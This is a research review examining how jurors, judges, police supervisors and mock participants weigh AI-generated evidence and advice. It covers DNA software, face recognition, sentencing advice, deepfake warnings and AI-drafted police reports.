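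The interviewees gave several reasons why judges and jurors miss this difference. One said that jurors have learned from television that DNA answers everything, and another that people think machines are reliable because they have no feelings. A third described a likelihood ratio of 800 octillion, which jurors hear as certainty. The error-rate cap limits this figure too. If the chance that a mix-up or contamination falsely implicated the defendant is 1 in 10,000, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of no more than about 10,000, however large the software's number is.

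The likelihood ratio also depends on which hypotheses are compared. A laboratory might compare the hypothesis that the DNA came from the defendant and two strangers with the hypothesis that it came from three strangers. If the real alternative is that the defendant's brother contributed, the ratio should be much lower, because brothers share a lot of DNA. Some defenders said that laboratories ran only the prosecution's hypotheses, and that asking for others could reveal the defence's strategy.

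Defence lawyers can also fail to notice that software was used. One interviewee said that public defenders had reports describing software results but did not recognise the wording. Jin and Salehi illustrate the difference in wording with two statements that both contain the figure 5 billion, one a traditional random match probability and the other a likelihood ratio. As they word the likelihood ratio, the evidence is 5 billion times more probable if the defendant did not contribute, which favours the defence, though few readers would notice. A plain statement that software interpreted the sample would help these lawyers, even if it did not help jurors.

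The interviews are good evidence of what defenders struggle with, but weaker evidence of what jurors think, because defenders see verdicts and hear judges' reasons but don't see deliberations. Defenders also said that prosecutors sometimes withdrew software evidence or offered a better plea deal when the defence came close to challenging it. If so, jurors may rarely hear the strongest criticism of the software.

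### When the examiner follows the algorithm

Jurors may take an examiner's agreement with a program as a second opinion. But automation bias affects trained examiners too, so the examiner is sometimes partly repeating the program's answer.

The clearest evidence comes from a 2012 study by Itiel Dror and colleagues, described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025). Police databases return a ranked list of prints that resemble the one from the crime scene. The researchers shuffled these lists before giving them to fingerprint examiners. Examiners spent longer on the print at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

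The 2025 paper tested something similar with faces. In the study, 149 members of the public acted as mock examiners and compared a photograph of a robber with three candidates that a face-recognition program had supposedly found. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On average, participants rated the top-scored candidate's similarity to the robber at 4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the others. The candidates were lookalikes, presumably all innocent, but 110 participants identified one of them as the robber. Most participants also did poorly on a memory check about the task, so some may not have been trying hard. The result is better evidence of how scores influence untrained people than of how professionals behave.

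How much an examiner's opinion adds depends on whether the examiner saw the program's result first. The face-comparison program described earlier had a likelihood ratio of 90, which raised a juror's probability from about 3% to 75%. Suppose an examiner who hasn't seen the score also declares a match, and this opinion has a likelihood ratio of 20. If the program and the examiner make mistakes independently, the combined ratio is 1,800 and the probability rises to about 98%. If the examiner only endorses the program's top candidate, the ratio is still 90 and the probability should stay at 75%. The testimony might sound the same in both cases, and jurors impressed by a long career would have even less reason to suspect a difference.

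In face-recognition cases, jurors may never learn that police used the program. One of the public defenders described how an officer picks a likely candidate from the ranked list, and a detective then shows that person's photograph to a witness alongside five others. If the witness picks the candidate, the prosecution presents an eyewitness identification. Defenders said they usually could not challenge the search, because the prosecution was not offering it as evidence. An AI label on the trial evidence would not disclose this use of AI unless it covered the steps that led to the suspect.

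Some fingerprint examiners have proposed removing the scores and shuffling the candidates before anyone compares the prints. The examiner's judgement would then be closer to a real second opinion. If a label disclosed only that the examiner used AI, jurors could not tell from it whether the laboratory had taken these steps.

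## AI advice and AI-assisted experts in mock trials

Only a handful of experiments have tested how people decide a criminal case when told that AI produced some of the advice or evidence. Most concern sentencing, bail or the risk of reoffending, and only a few concern guilt.

### A judge and an AI that disagree

In Japan, professional judges and members of the public together decide both the verdict and the sentence. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) asked whom lay people would follow if a judge recommended one sentence and an AI recommended the opposite.

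In their first experiment, 1,735 Japanese adults read about a woman who strangled her husband in his sleep. The instructions described the judge as "a very experienced veteran" and explained that the AI "has machine-learned a great deal of case law". The judge and the AI had the same information about the defendant. For half the participants, the judge recommended prison and the AI a suspended sentence, and for the other half the recommendations were swapped. In some versions the husband had regularly abused her, and in others she was fed up with him and his chronic illness. Participants then chose a sentence on a scale from 1 (suspended) to 8 (prison).

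The researchers dropped 948 people who got any of three factual questions about the story wrong. The remaining 787 averaged 3.43 when the husband had been abusive and 5.20 when he had not. Whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made no detectable difference. Watamura and colleagues had expected the judge to have more influence in the abuse case, because people doubt that AI understands emotions, but they found no sign of this.

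The second experiment included 860 of the 1,731 people recruited. In its case, a man killed his mother, either because she had terminal cancer and wanted to die or because he resented her pressure to move out. The averages were 3.64 and 5.98, respectively, and the source of the prison recommendation again had no significant effect.

Watamura and colleagues conclude that people deferred to the judge and the AI equally, but their design can't show that anyone deferred to either. Suppose a participant would choose 4 without advice, and the judge's and the AI's recommendations each shift the answer by 1 point. The two recommendations always conflict, so the shifts cancel out and the answer is still 4, as it would be if the participant ignored both. To distinguish these cases, the study needed a group that received no advice, or advice from only one source.

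The design is good at detecting a preference, though. If the judge shifted a participant's choice by 1 point and the AI shifted it by half a point, the participant would choose 4.5 when the judge recommended prison and 3.5 when the AI did. The gap between the groups would be 1 point, twice the difference in influence.

### "Not significant" and "no effect"

A result that is not statistically significant is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with a large one. An experiment with ten participants would rarely find a significant effect, and failing to find one would not prove that judges and AIs are equally persuasive.

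An equivalence test can show that an effect is negligible. Researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the data rule out effects that large. Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, ran this test on the Japanese data. Xie set the limits at 0.20 standard deviations in either direction, about half a point on the eight-point scale, and required the whole 90% confidence interval to fall between them.

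| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Change in sentence when the judge, not the AI, recommended prison | +0.04 points | −0.24 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.28 to 0.35 | −0.51 to 0.04 |
| In standard deviations | 0.015 | −0.102 |
| Negligible by Xie's test? | Yes (p = 0.003) | Inconclusive (p = 0.051) |
| Change in sentence with mitigating facts | −1.76 points | −2.37 points |

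In the second experiment, the minus sign means that participants leaned slightly more towards prison when the AI recommended it than when the judge did. They may have given the AI's advice a little more weight, but the difference could also be due to chance.

Whether each experiment passes depends on the limit. The first would pass at 0.15 standard deviations but fail at 0.10, and the second would pass at 0.25. The usual limit of 0.20 is a convention in psychology and has no legal basis. It is about the size of the average penalty for AI that Zehnle and colleagues found in consumer research, so the first experiment rules out a preference of that size for the judge. But half a point could matter to a defendant on the borderline between prison and a suspended sentence.

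The evidence is much clearer that the facts of the case mattered more than who gave the advice. Even in the second experiment, mitigating facts had about ten times the effect of the source. Xie also found no significant source effect after including everyone who had failed the factual questions, so the heavy exclusions probably did not create the result.

Neither experiment involved a working AI. Participants saw a one-line description and a recommendation, with no reasons, error rate or cross-examination. The weight people give to AI may also depend on the stakes. Watamura and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hayashi and colleagues, in which mock jurors in a robbery-homicide case followed sentencing requests from both experts and AI, but deferred more to the human experts when they wanted a heavier sentence in more crucial decisions.

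### Risk assessments by experts and machines

*Publics' Perceptions of Machine Learning Based Risk Assessments* (Fine, 2021), a master's thesis, compared responses to identical findings from a person and a machine. In the first study, 361 of 387 American participants remained after exclusions. They read that a jury had convicted a man of setting fire to his ex-girlfriend's workplace, and that a neuroscientist had scanned his brain to estimate his risk of reoffending.

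In one version, the neuroscientist interpreted the scan himself and testified, "I identified Mr. Adams as someone of low risk". In the other, software analysed the scan using "machine learning—a form of artificial intelligence", and the neuroscientist testified that "the computer program identified Mr. Adams as someone of low risk". Other participants read the same testimony with "high risk" instead of "low risk".

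Participants rated the machine's method less ethical than the expert's, with an average of 3.75 out of 9 compared with 4.48. They were also less willing to see it used in sentencing. But they did not find it significantly less accurate or believable, and they recommended about the same punishment.

Participants recommended about the same punishment whether the assessment was high risk or low risk. If the advice didn't affect punishment, its source could hardly have done so, so these results don't show that people rely on AI despite disapproving of it.

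Participants' ratings of how likely Adams was to reoffend are a better test. These averaged 7.05 out of 9 after a high-risk assessment and 6.31 after a low-risk one, so the advice had some influence. That influence did not differ significantly between the expert and the machine. Participants also believed the high-risk assessment much more than the low-risk one, whether it came from the expert or the machine, presumably because they already thought an arsonist was dangerous.

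In the second study, 447 participants set bail in three cases, each with a different method of assessing risk. The methods were an interview with a forensic psychologist, a checklist that awarded points, and a program that "uses artificial intelligence to predict a defendant's level of risk". All three rated the defendant a "generally low risk".

Participants chose between release, bail and jail in much the same way whether the risk rating came from the AI, the psychologist or the checklist. When the rating was low, they judged the defendant slightly more dangerous if it came from the AI (4.56 out of 9) than if it came from the psychologist (4.21), which suggests that they trusted the AI's rating slightly less. But the score was 4.57 when the low rating came from the checklist, so they may have had less faith in formulas of any kind.

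When asked which method they would recommend, participants rated the psychologist 72 out of 100, the checklist 64 and the AI 54. These ratings differed much more than their judgments of the defendants did, so a survey of attitudes would probably overstate how much jurors discount an AI risk score.

### Police, lawyers and judges

*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour among professionals. It surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or law in autumn 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. About 42% had been lawyers or law students, 31% paralegals and 29% police, with some overlap. Fewer than 3% had been judges, so the results provide little evidence about judges who decide cases without a jury.

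Respondents read eight short profiles of real defendants from Florida and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw another estimate and could revise their own. The researchers varied the source of this advice but kept the estimate the same. The source was a survey of 286 people "like yourself", a judge with more than ten years' experience, or an algorithm "developed by computer scientists and criminal justice researchers" using thousands of past records.

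Because respondents answered twice, the researchers could calculate how much weight they gave the advice:

weight of advice = change in estimate ÷ distance between first estimate and advice

Someone who starts at 30%, sees advice of 50% and settles on 35% has moved 5 of the 20 points toward the advice, a weight of 0.25. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

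Most respondents trusted themselves more than any adviser, with 79% giving the advice less than half the weight in their final estimates. But they gave the algorithm's advice about 6% more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12% more than the survey's. The algorithm and the judge did not differ significantly on a second measure, how close the final estimate came to the advice.

Respondents' comments about algorithms often did not match their behavior. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but changed every forecast to match the algorithm's. Another called algorithms good but gave their advice no weight. This is a reason to be cautious about the many label experiments that only ask people how much they trust AI.

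In a sentencing task, a defendant had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. State guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, but an adviser recommended 2. Respondents stayed closest to the recommendation when it came from a prosecutor or a probation officer. They followed an experienced judge and an algorithm less closely, and about equally. As one explanation, Kennedy and colleagues suggest that a prosecutor who asks for leniency is unusually persuasive because prosecutors normally want the opposite.

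In the risk and sentencing tasks, the algorithm was described impressively, and each respondent saw advice from only one source per case. An officer's admission that a chatbot drafted the police report would not include such a description. The study is good evidence that professionals don't automatically reject a machine's advice, but it doesn't show that they would react the same way to every AI label.

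### Facial recognition

A third task in the same survey came closer to a question of fact. Respondents imagined being a judge deciding whether to let police search a robbery suspect's home. The identification was always "75% (probable)" certain, but it came from either an anonymous informant who had seen the security footage on television, an eyewitness who had looked through mugshots, or a facial-recognition program that had analysed the footage.

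Support for the warrant was about 5% higher with the program or the eyewitness than with the informant. The paper's introduction states that respondents relied on algorithms more than on eyewitnesses, but the results show almost no difference between the two.

Equal trust in the program and the eyewitness may not be warranted. In *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification*, the facial-recognition system FaceNet outperformed eyewitnesses even when the video was poor, though it still made mistakes. Its matches with the highest similarity scores were accurate. If police software performs as well, respondents gave the program too little credit relative to the eyewitness. But the researchers tested only one system and did not examine whether eyewitnesses do worse with faces of another race. They recommend replicating the study with the proprietary systems that police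 use.

Published experiments on how mock jurors respond to facial-recognition evidence are hard to find. Sanford's student poster, *Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making* (2025), outlined one. Students would read a trial transcript in which the main evidence was an eyewitness, a facial-recognition match or physical evidence unrelated to the face, and then give a verdict. This could show which kind of evidence jurors find most convincing, but not whether they can recognise a bad match.

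In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the state must disclose any use of facial recognition in a criminal investigation, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026). EPIC, a privacy organisation, filed a brief in the case. The disclosure goes to the defence, whose lawyers must then decide whether telling the jury about the software would make jurors doubt the identification or believe it more.

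### Experts who use AI

*Hypothetical Courtroom*, a student project, is the most direct test of an AI-assisted expert, but it deserves little weight. Mock jurors read one of four versions of a trial with a psychopathic defendant. The versions differed in the expert's gender and in whether the expert presented brain images or only described the findings. The jurors lost confidence in the expert after they learned that the expert had used AI.

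In a before-and-after comparison like this, people who learn one new fact and then rate their confidence again may guess that the fact is supposed to change their answer. To check for this, a control group could have learned something harmless about the expert, such as which word processor the expert used. Lower confidence in the expert also may not affect the verdict.

Real judges who have criticised experts for using AI have usually had other grounds for criticism as well. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes a Minnesota case in which the state's attorney general submitted a declaration on deepfakes by the Stanford professor Jeff Hancock. Hancock had drafted it with help from a language model, and it cited two nonexistent articles and misattributed a third. The court excluded the declaration because these errors had damaged his credibility.

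In another case, described by the accountancy body AICPA & CIMA, a judge criticised an expert for checking his calculations with Microsoft Copilot. The expert insisted that this was accepted practice but could not name a publication that supported this. The judge also found parts of his testimony "entirely speculative", so his use of AI was probably not the only reason the judge found him not credible.

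The Minnesota court knew about false citations, and the second judge knew that the expert could not support his method. Mock jurors who learn only that an expert used AI cannot tell whether it invented a source, which would justify their loss of confidence, or just tidied the prose, which would not.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked participants to judge guilt with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three cases, one each of homicide, threats and trespassing. Each case had seven witness statements that pointed either to guilt or to innocence. A fictitious "Artificial Intelligence system" then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

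One group saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement of guilt as high, medium or low. The other group gave their own judgement first. The table shows how many participants agreed with the witnesses in the case where the AI was wrong.

| | Saw the AI's rating first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with the AI's rating off the screen | 36.8% | 66.2% |
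| Confirming or changing the AI's rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |

People who judged the case before seeing the AI's wrong rating did much better, but only until they saw it. Of the 74 people in that group, 49 judged the case correctly by themselves, but only 32 gave the correct answer once they had to confirm or change the AI's rating. By then the two groups no longer differed significantly.

Only 25 of the 150 participants ended up with the AI's wrong answer, while 58 gave the correct one. The remaining 67 must have chosen "medium", so the wrong advice mostly made people unsure.

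In a criminal trial, unsure jurors should acquit, so this kind of doubt could do more damage in some cases than in others. In the second experiment, 260 Spanish-speaking participants rated guilt from 0 to 100 across nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, the average rating was 18 among people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating and 28 among those who judged after seeing it. Neither figure is close to a conviction. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71, and a drop of that size could lead some jurors to acquit. However, these were average ratings, not verdicts, and a wrong AI rating might push a more ambiguous case towards conviction.

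Correct advice helped less. People who saw it first did better in Experiment 1, but this advantage was not statistically significant in Experiment 2, which had more cases and a finer scale.

Agudo and colleagues suggest that people decide first, then use AI as a second opinion, and send disagreements to a third party such as a committee. Courts could apply this to laboratory examiners or prison officials more easily than to jurors, who normally hear all the evidence, including any AI output, before they decide.

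Officials may also defer to a program's advice more in their jobs than participants do in an experiment. Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, a program that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. They report that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, even though only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. The program may be right about most low-risk prisoners, so the low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that officials defer blindly. But an official who handles these ratings every day has less time, and perhaps less incentive, to question them than a participant with a few vivid cases.

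Neither experiment included a human adviser. A wrong rating from a police analyst might have confused participants just as much, so the results show the harm of wrong advice but not the effect of labeling it as AI.

### The missing experiment

To measure how a label affects people's ability to tell accurate output from inaccurate output, an experiment must vary both the label and the output's accuracy, but experiments on courtroom decisions have generally varied only one.

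| | Compares AI with a person or with no AI | Varies whether the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Watamura and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Fine | Yes | No |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Yes | No |
| *Hypothetical Courtroom* | Only before and after disclosure | No |
| *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* | Yes | No |
| Agudo and colleagues | No | Yes |

The bullet-matching experiment in the fifth row comes close, but its algorithm always supported the examiner. Fine varied whether the risk was high or low, but the defendant was invented, so neither answer was wrong. Kennedy and colleagues took real defendants from a dataset in which journalists had already compared predictions with later offences. In principle, a new study with the same profiles could check whether the algorithm's advice made people's estimates more accurate.

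Much of the growing research on jurors and AI does not examine how jurors weigh evidence that AI produced. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), for example, 199 mock jurors instead divided fault for an injury among the victim, the people who deployed and used an AI system, and the system itself. About a third assigned some blame to the AI. The study is useful for lawsuits about harm that AI causes.

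Cost is probably one reason for the gap. If half of mock jurors convict without a label, researchers need about 780 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in convictions. Detecting a 10-point change in discrimination takes four times as many, about 3,100. Samples that large are feasible, since Watamura and colleagues recruited 3,466 people across their two experiments, but the factual questions eliminated more than half of them.

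Giving each participant several cases would reduce the number of participants needed. Researchers could reuse the nine cases from Agudo and colleagues, in which the witnesses make the right answer clear, and attribute the same ratings to an AI, a human analyst or an unnamed source. A further group would see no ratings. If people followed the wrong ratings equally often whatever the source, the label would not be helping them. If the AI label led them to reject the wrong ratings and keep the right ones, that would be the first direct support for lawmakers' assumption.

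## Warnings on deepfakes and on AI-written police reports

A warning goes further than an AI label because it also tells the reader that the item is or may be false. Deepfakes are videos, images or sound recordings that AI has made or altered so that people seem to do or say things they never did. In experiments, many people who accept a warning that something is a deepfake still rely on what they saw, even though warnings ought to work best on deepfakes. Someone who accepts that a confession is a deepfake, for example, has no reason to treat it as evidence of guilt. Most participants were members of the public answering questions online, not mock jurors, though several tasks asked them to judge someone's guilt.

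### Confessions that viewers believed were fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, report three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret, in which an invented local official named John Carter told a friend in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Clark and Lewandowsky print the script in *Seeing is Believing*. For the fake version, the researchers replaced the face of the actor playing Carter with another actor's. A control group saw the real recording with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words.

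Some participants first read a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a general warning, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes). The midpoint meant "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer for someone with no evidence.

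In the third experiment, British participants watched Amelia Palmer, an invented vegan influencer, apologise to her followers for eating a burger. The researchers generated the fake version with AI trained on a three-minute clip of the actor. The table shows how many people in the second and third experiments thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
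|---|---|---|---|
| Carter, fake video | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Carter, real video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Palmer, fake video | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Palmer, real video | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

The figure was 10.4% in the control group for the Carter video. Average guilt ratings followed much the same pattern. They were 2.14 among people who saw the fake Carter video without a warning, 0.62 among those who saw it with the specific warning, and −0.29 in the control group. The specific warning therefore removed about 63% of the video's effect on the ratings.

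Some of the warned viewers didn't believe the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. Among these, 53.8% in the first experiment, 44.7% in the second and 50.0% in the third still relied on the video's content to conclude that the person was guilty, a total of 64 people out of 129 across the three experiments.

Clark and Lewandowsky describe these viewers as knowing that the video was fake, which may be too strong. Their coding combined "maybe", "probably" and "definitely", so the group probably includes people who only leaned toward thinking it was fake. An unsure viewer can reasonably have some suspicion of the person shown. Suppose 10 of every 100 flagged confessions are real, only guilty people make real confessions, and forgers target guilty and innocent people equally often. Then the 10 people who really confessed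 are guilty, as are 45 of the 90 people in the fakes, so the probability of guilt is 55%. If half the flagged confessions are real, it is 75%.

Many viewers seem to have put little trust in the warning. Among those who thought the video was fake, only 42% in the first experiment and 20% in the third mentioned the warning as a reason. Most pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect.

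The researchers also excluded anyone who couldn't recall where Carter had hidden the money. They meant to remove careless participants, but they may also have removed people who stopped listening because they believed the warning.

Clark and Lewandowsky's main caveat is that participants had to judge an invented man on the basis of an invented fake, which the researchers call "nested fiction". A film audience can think a character is guilty of murder while knowing that the film is fiction, and some participants may likewise have treated the video as the researchers' way of telling them what Carter had done. The researchers found no hint of this in participants' written explanations but could not rule it out. Jurors know that the defendant is a real person, so they are less likely to be confused in this way, and the share of jurors who rely on a known fake could be well below half.

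The table also offers some evidence on whether warnings help viewers tell real videos from fakes. Without a warning, viewers believed the real and fake confessions about equally. With the specific warning, more people believed the real confession than the fake, by 19 points for Carter and 23 for Palmer, even though the warning on the real video was untrue. Perhaps the warning made people look harder and notice flaws in the fakes. But each group had only 34 to 60 people, and in the Carter experiment warnings did not affect guilt ratings significantly more for the fake than for the real video. The fakes also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would give a careful viewer fewer flaws to find.

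### Why the false account survives

A judge would normally exclude a video that everybody agreed was fake. Jurors are more likely to face this problem if they saw a fake online before the trial, or if the two sides disagree about whether a video is real and an expert persuades the jury that it is fake.

People keep using information even after someone has clearly and credibly corrected it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. One explanation is that people understand an event by building a mental model of it, a connected account of who did what and why. A correction can remove a piece of that account without replacing it. People find the gap uncomfortable, so they keep using the old piece even if they know it is unreliable.

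*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) applies this explanation to two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run in which a witness saw a white car speed away, along with a statement about the state of the roads by a local politician, Christian Whittaker. Most participants then saw a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman claimed to have recognised Whittaker at the wheel. Before watching it, half of these viewers read that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false".

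The warning lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt, but people who read it still thought him guiltier than did a control group that had read only the briefing. The fake witness identified the driver and the briefing didn't, so viewers who rejected her account may have kept blaming Whittaker because they had no other culprit. The researchers did not test this explanation, for instance by giving some participants evidence against another driver. If it is right, it puts defendants at a disadvantage, since they don't have to prove who else committed the crime and often can't.

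In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Participants gave lower guilt ratings when the voiceover discredited her, and the published statistics imply that even those who had read the warning did so. The voiceover should not have affected anyone who had disregarded the video, because a fabricated witness's character has no bearing on who was driving. The warning and the discrediting voiceover together removed only about half of the video's effect.

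These warnings were also easier to notice than most real ones. Participants saw the warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds, immediately before the video.

### Finding one fake among five videos

A less specific warning leaves viewers to find the fake themselves. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, tested this on 1,093 people in the UK with five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. Two groups had no warning. One saw five genuine clips, and 34.1% of them noticed something out of the ordinary. In the other group, one of the five clips was a well-known deepfake, and 32.9% did.

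The researchers told a third group, of 365 people, that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake and asked them to pick out the fakes. Only 21.6% chose just the deepfake, and everyone else wrongly picked at least one genuine clip. About 45% chose more than one clip, and 60.7% of those who chose only one picked a genuine clip.

This is a poor result, but people did better than chance. Those who picked only one clip were right 39.3% of the time, while a random pick would be right 20% of the time. The scoring was also strict. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone who judges each video correctly 65% of the time has only about a 12% chance of getting all five right.

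It is harder to say whether the warning made people suspicious of genuine clips. The unwarned groups were asked about anything out of the ordinary, not about fakes, so nobody knows how many genuine clips they would have called fake. People who had already heard of deepfakes showed some signs of blanket scepticism. In the unwarned groups, they were about 12 percentage points more likely than others to report something odd, but seeing a deepfake made no significant difference to how often they did so.

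Training may have a similar effect. Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, in *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, describe an experiment at Swansea University in which participants learned how well they had done at spotting deepfakes. The feedback made them more likely to suspect later videos but didn't make them more accurate.

If a judge tells jurors only that some recordings may be fake, they are in roughly the same position as Lewis's third group. A lawyer can at least ask an expert to examine each recording instead of relying on the naked eye.

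### Belief and doubt spread to other evidence

A warning on one item can make the items around it seem more or less credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes research on the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some items make people find the others more credible, even after someone has explained the labelling policy to them. A prosecutor used to seeing AI notices on police reports might therefore put too much trust in a report without one, even though the officer may have used a chatbot the law doesn't cover.

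A general warning about deepfakes can also make people discount real videos. In the Carter experiment, it lowered the average guilt rating for the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49, although it did not make people significantly more likely to think the video was fake. It lowered the rating for the fake confession about twice as much, from 2.14 to 0.73. Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that people should avoid general warnings about deepfakes altogether, but whether a warning does more good than harm depends on how many of the videos people see are fake, and in a courtroom that should be very few.

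In the hit-and-run experiments, the warning about the podcast clip also made people trust the voiceover less. This added doubt may be reasonable, because a party that submits one forged recording gives jurors good reason to check its other exhibits.

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage deepfakes give people who dismiss real recordings as fake. Politicians already try this. In 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that photographs of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were fake (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, *Deepest Fakes*, 2026).

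The tactic has had little success in court so far. Jenkins and colleagues mention the trial of Guy Reffitt, who took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and a lawsuit against Tesla in which somebody argued that an interview with Elon Musk might be a deepfake. They also cite Raffaella Spone, who was wrongly accused of making deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading teammates. Her case shows that a defendant can also be the victim of a false claim that footage is fake. Jenkins and colleagues found no use of the tactic in trials for mass atrocities, but they expect it to become more popular.

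The real confessions in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments give a rough idea of how well a false claim of fakery might work. When participants read that the real Carter video was a deepfake, the share who thought him guilty because of the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A drop that size could easily hang a jury. For Palmer, the share fell only from 83.3% to 78.9%, and the drop in her average guilt rating was not significant. In court, the warning would come from a lawyer with an obvious motive rather than from an apparently neutral source, as it did in these experiments, and the other side could call the person who made the recording.

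A rule like the US committee's draft on deepfakes could help keep baseless claims from the jury by requiring a party to produce some evidence of fabrication first.

### What mock jurors said about a real video

The nearest evidence on jurors comes from the TRUE project, which studies trust in user-generated evidence, or recordings ordinary people make on their own devices that are later used in legal cases. In September 2023 the project staged a fictional criminal trial around a real video of an airstrike in Yemen. Researchers showed a recording of the trial to mock jurors, then transcribed and analysed their deliberations.

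Deepfakes were not a central concern for these jurors, according to Jenkins and colleagues. They generally accepted that the video was authentic because they trusted the expert witnesses who had analysed it. They spent more time on whether the evidence as a whole proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. They still had several reservations about the video's source, because the person who filmed it wasn't available to testify.

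This is partly reassuring, since the jurors asked a sensible question about the video and did not dismiss it. But the exercise had no comparison group, so we can't tell what they would have done without the experts, or if a lawyer had called the video fake. It also took place in 2023, when realistic fake video was much less familiar.

Diamantis and colleagues would probably see these deliberations as a good sign, because the mock jurors asked where the video came from. They argue that courts should prepare for fakes that no expert can detect, and can handle them as they have always handled lying witnesses, by examining where evidence came from and how it fits with everything else. But their argument assumes that jurors will stop using a recording once the other side has discredited it, and the Carter and Whittaker experiments suggest that they will only partly do so.

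### Supervisors who could not spot the AI

Warning readers about AI-drafted police reports is harder than warning them about deepfakes. There may be no intent to deceive, and most of the report may be right, so readers need to know which sentence is wrong.

The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that AI drafts of witness statements in a British police pilot were harder to read than those officers wrote and sometimes contained invented content.

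A supervisor is usually the first person who could catch such errors. Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 92 American police supervisors, who averaged almost 22 years' experience of approving reports, to assess 80 reports from an earlier randomised trial. Officers had drafted 20 of them with Axon's Draft One, according to the ACLU. The supervisors didn't know which ones, and when they tried to tell, they did no better than chance.

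Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The ACLU takes this as a sign that AI doesn't fool experienced police managers. The supervisors also rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete. The software works only from the transcript of the recording, so it misses whatever nobody said aloud. But the supervisors approved both kinds of report equally often, about 22% of the time, and noticing a problem does little to protect a defendant if the supervisor still approves the report.

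The difference in accuracy ratings would also probably not have been significant after a correction for testing six ratings at once. The supervisors had not been at the incidents, so they could only judge how accurate a report seemed.

This is a good argument for labelling AI-drafted reports, because readers who can't recognise AI writing will know that AI drafted a report only if someone tells them. But the supervisors would not have learned from the label what was missing from the report.

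### When an error gets into memory

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested how errors in an AI-drafted police report affect people who already know what happened. The 432 participants first read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report of it, which was either accurate or contained false details. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

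The false details made participants' memories less accurate and changed how they saw the incident. The effect was stronger in people who identified strongly with the police. Memory researchers have found this pattern many times with misleading information from other sources. A common explanation is that people remember a detail but not where they learned it, so they can mistake something from the second account for part of the first.

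The researchers tested two safeguards: active error-monitoring, in which participants reviewed the report for mistakes, and watching the body-camera footage. The published abstract calls the safeguards "largely effective". An earlier conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, describes them as giving "partial protection". Both descriptions could be true if the safeguards removed most but not all of the harm.

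The safeguards did not include a plain label, so the experiment can't show whether a sentence like the one California requires would have protected anyone's memory. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that shares two researchers with the experiment, is the closest test. Participants read a misleading article written by AI. A simple disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading did not change how much the article influenced their reasoning. A stronger warning succeeded in lowering trust in AI, as it was designed to, but people relied on the article's false content about as much as before. Correcting the specific false claims worked better.

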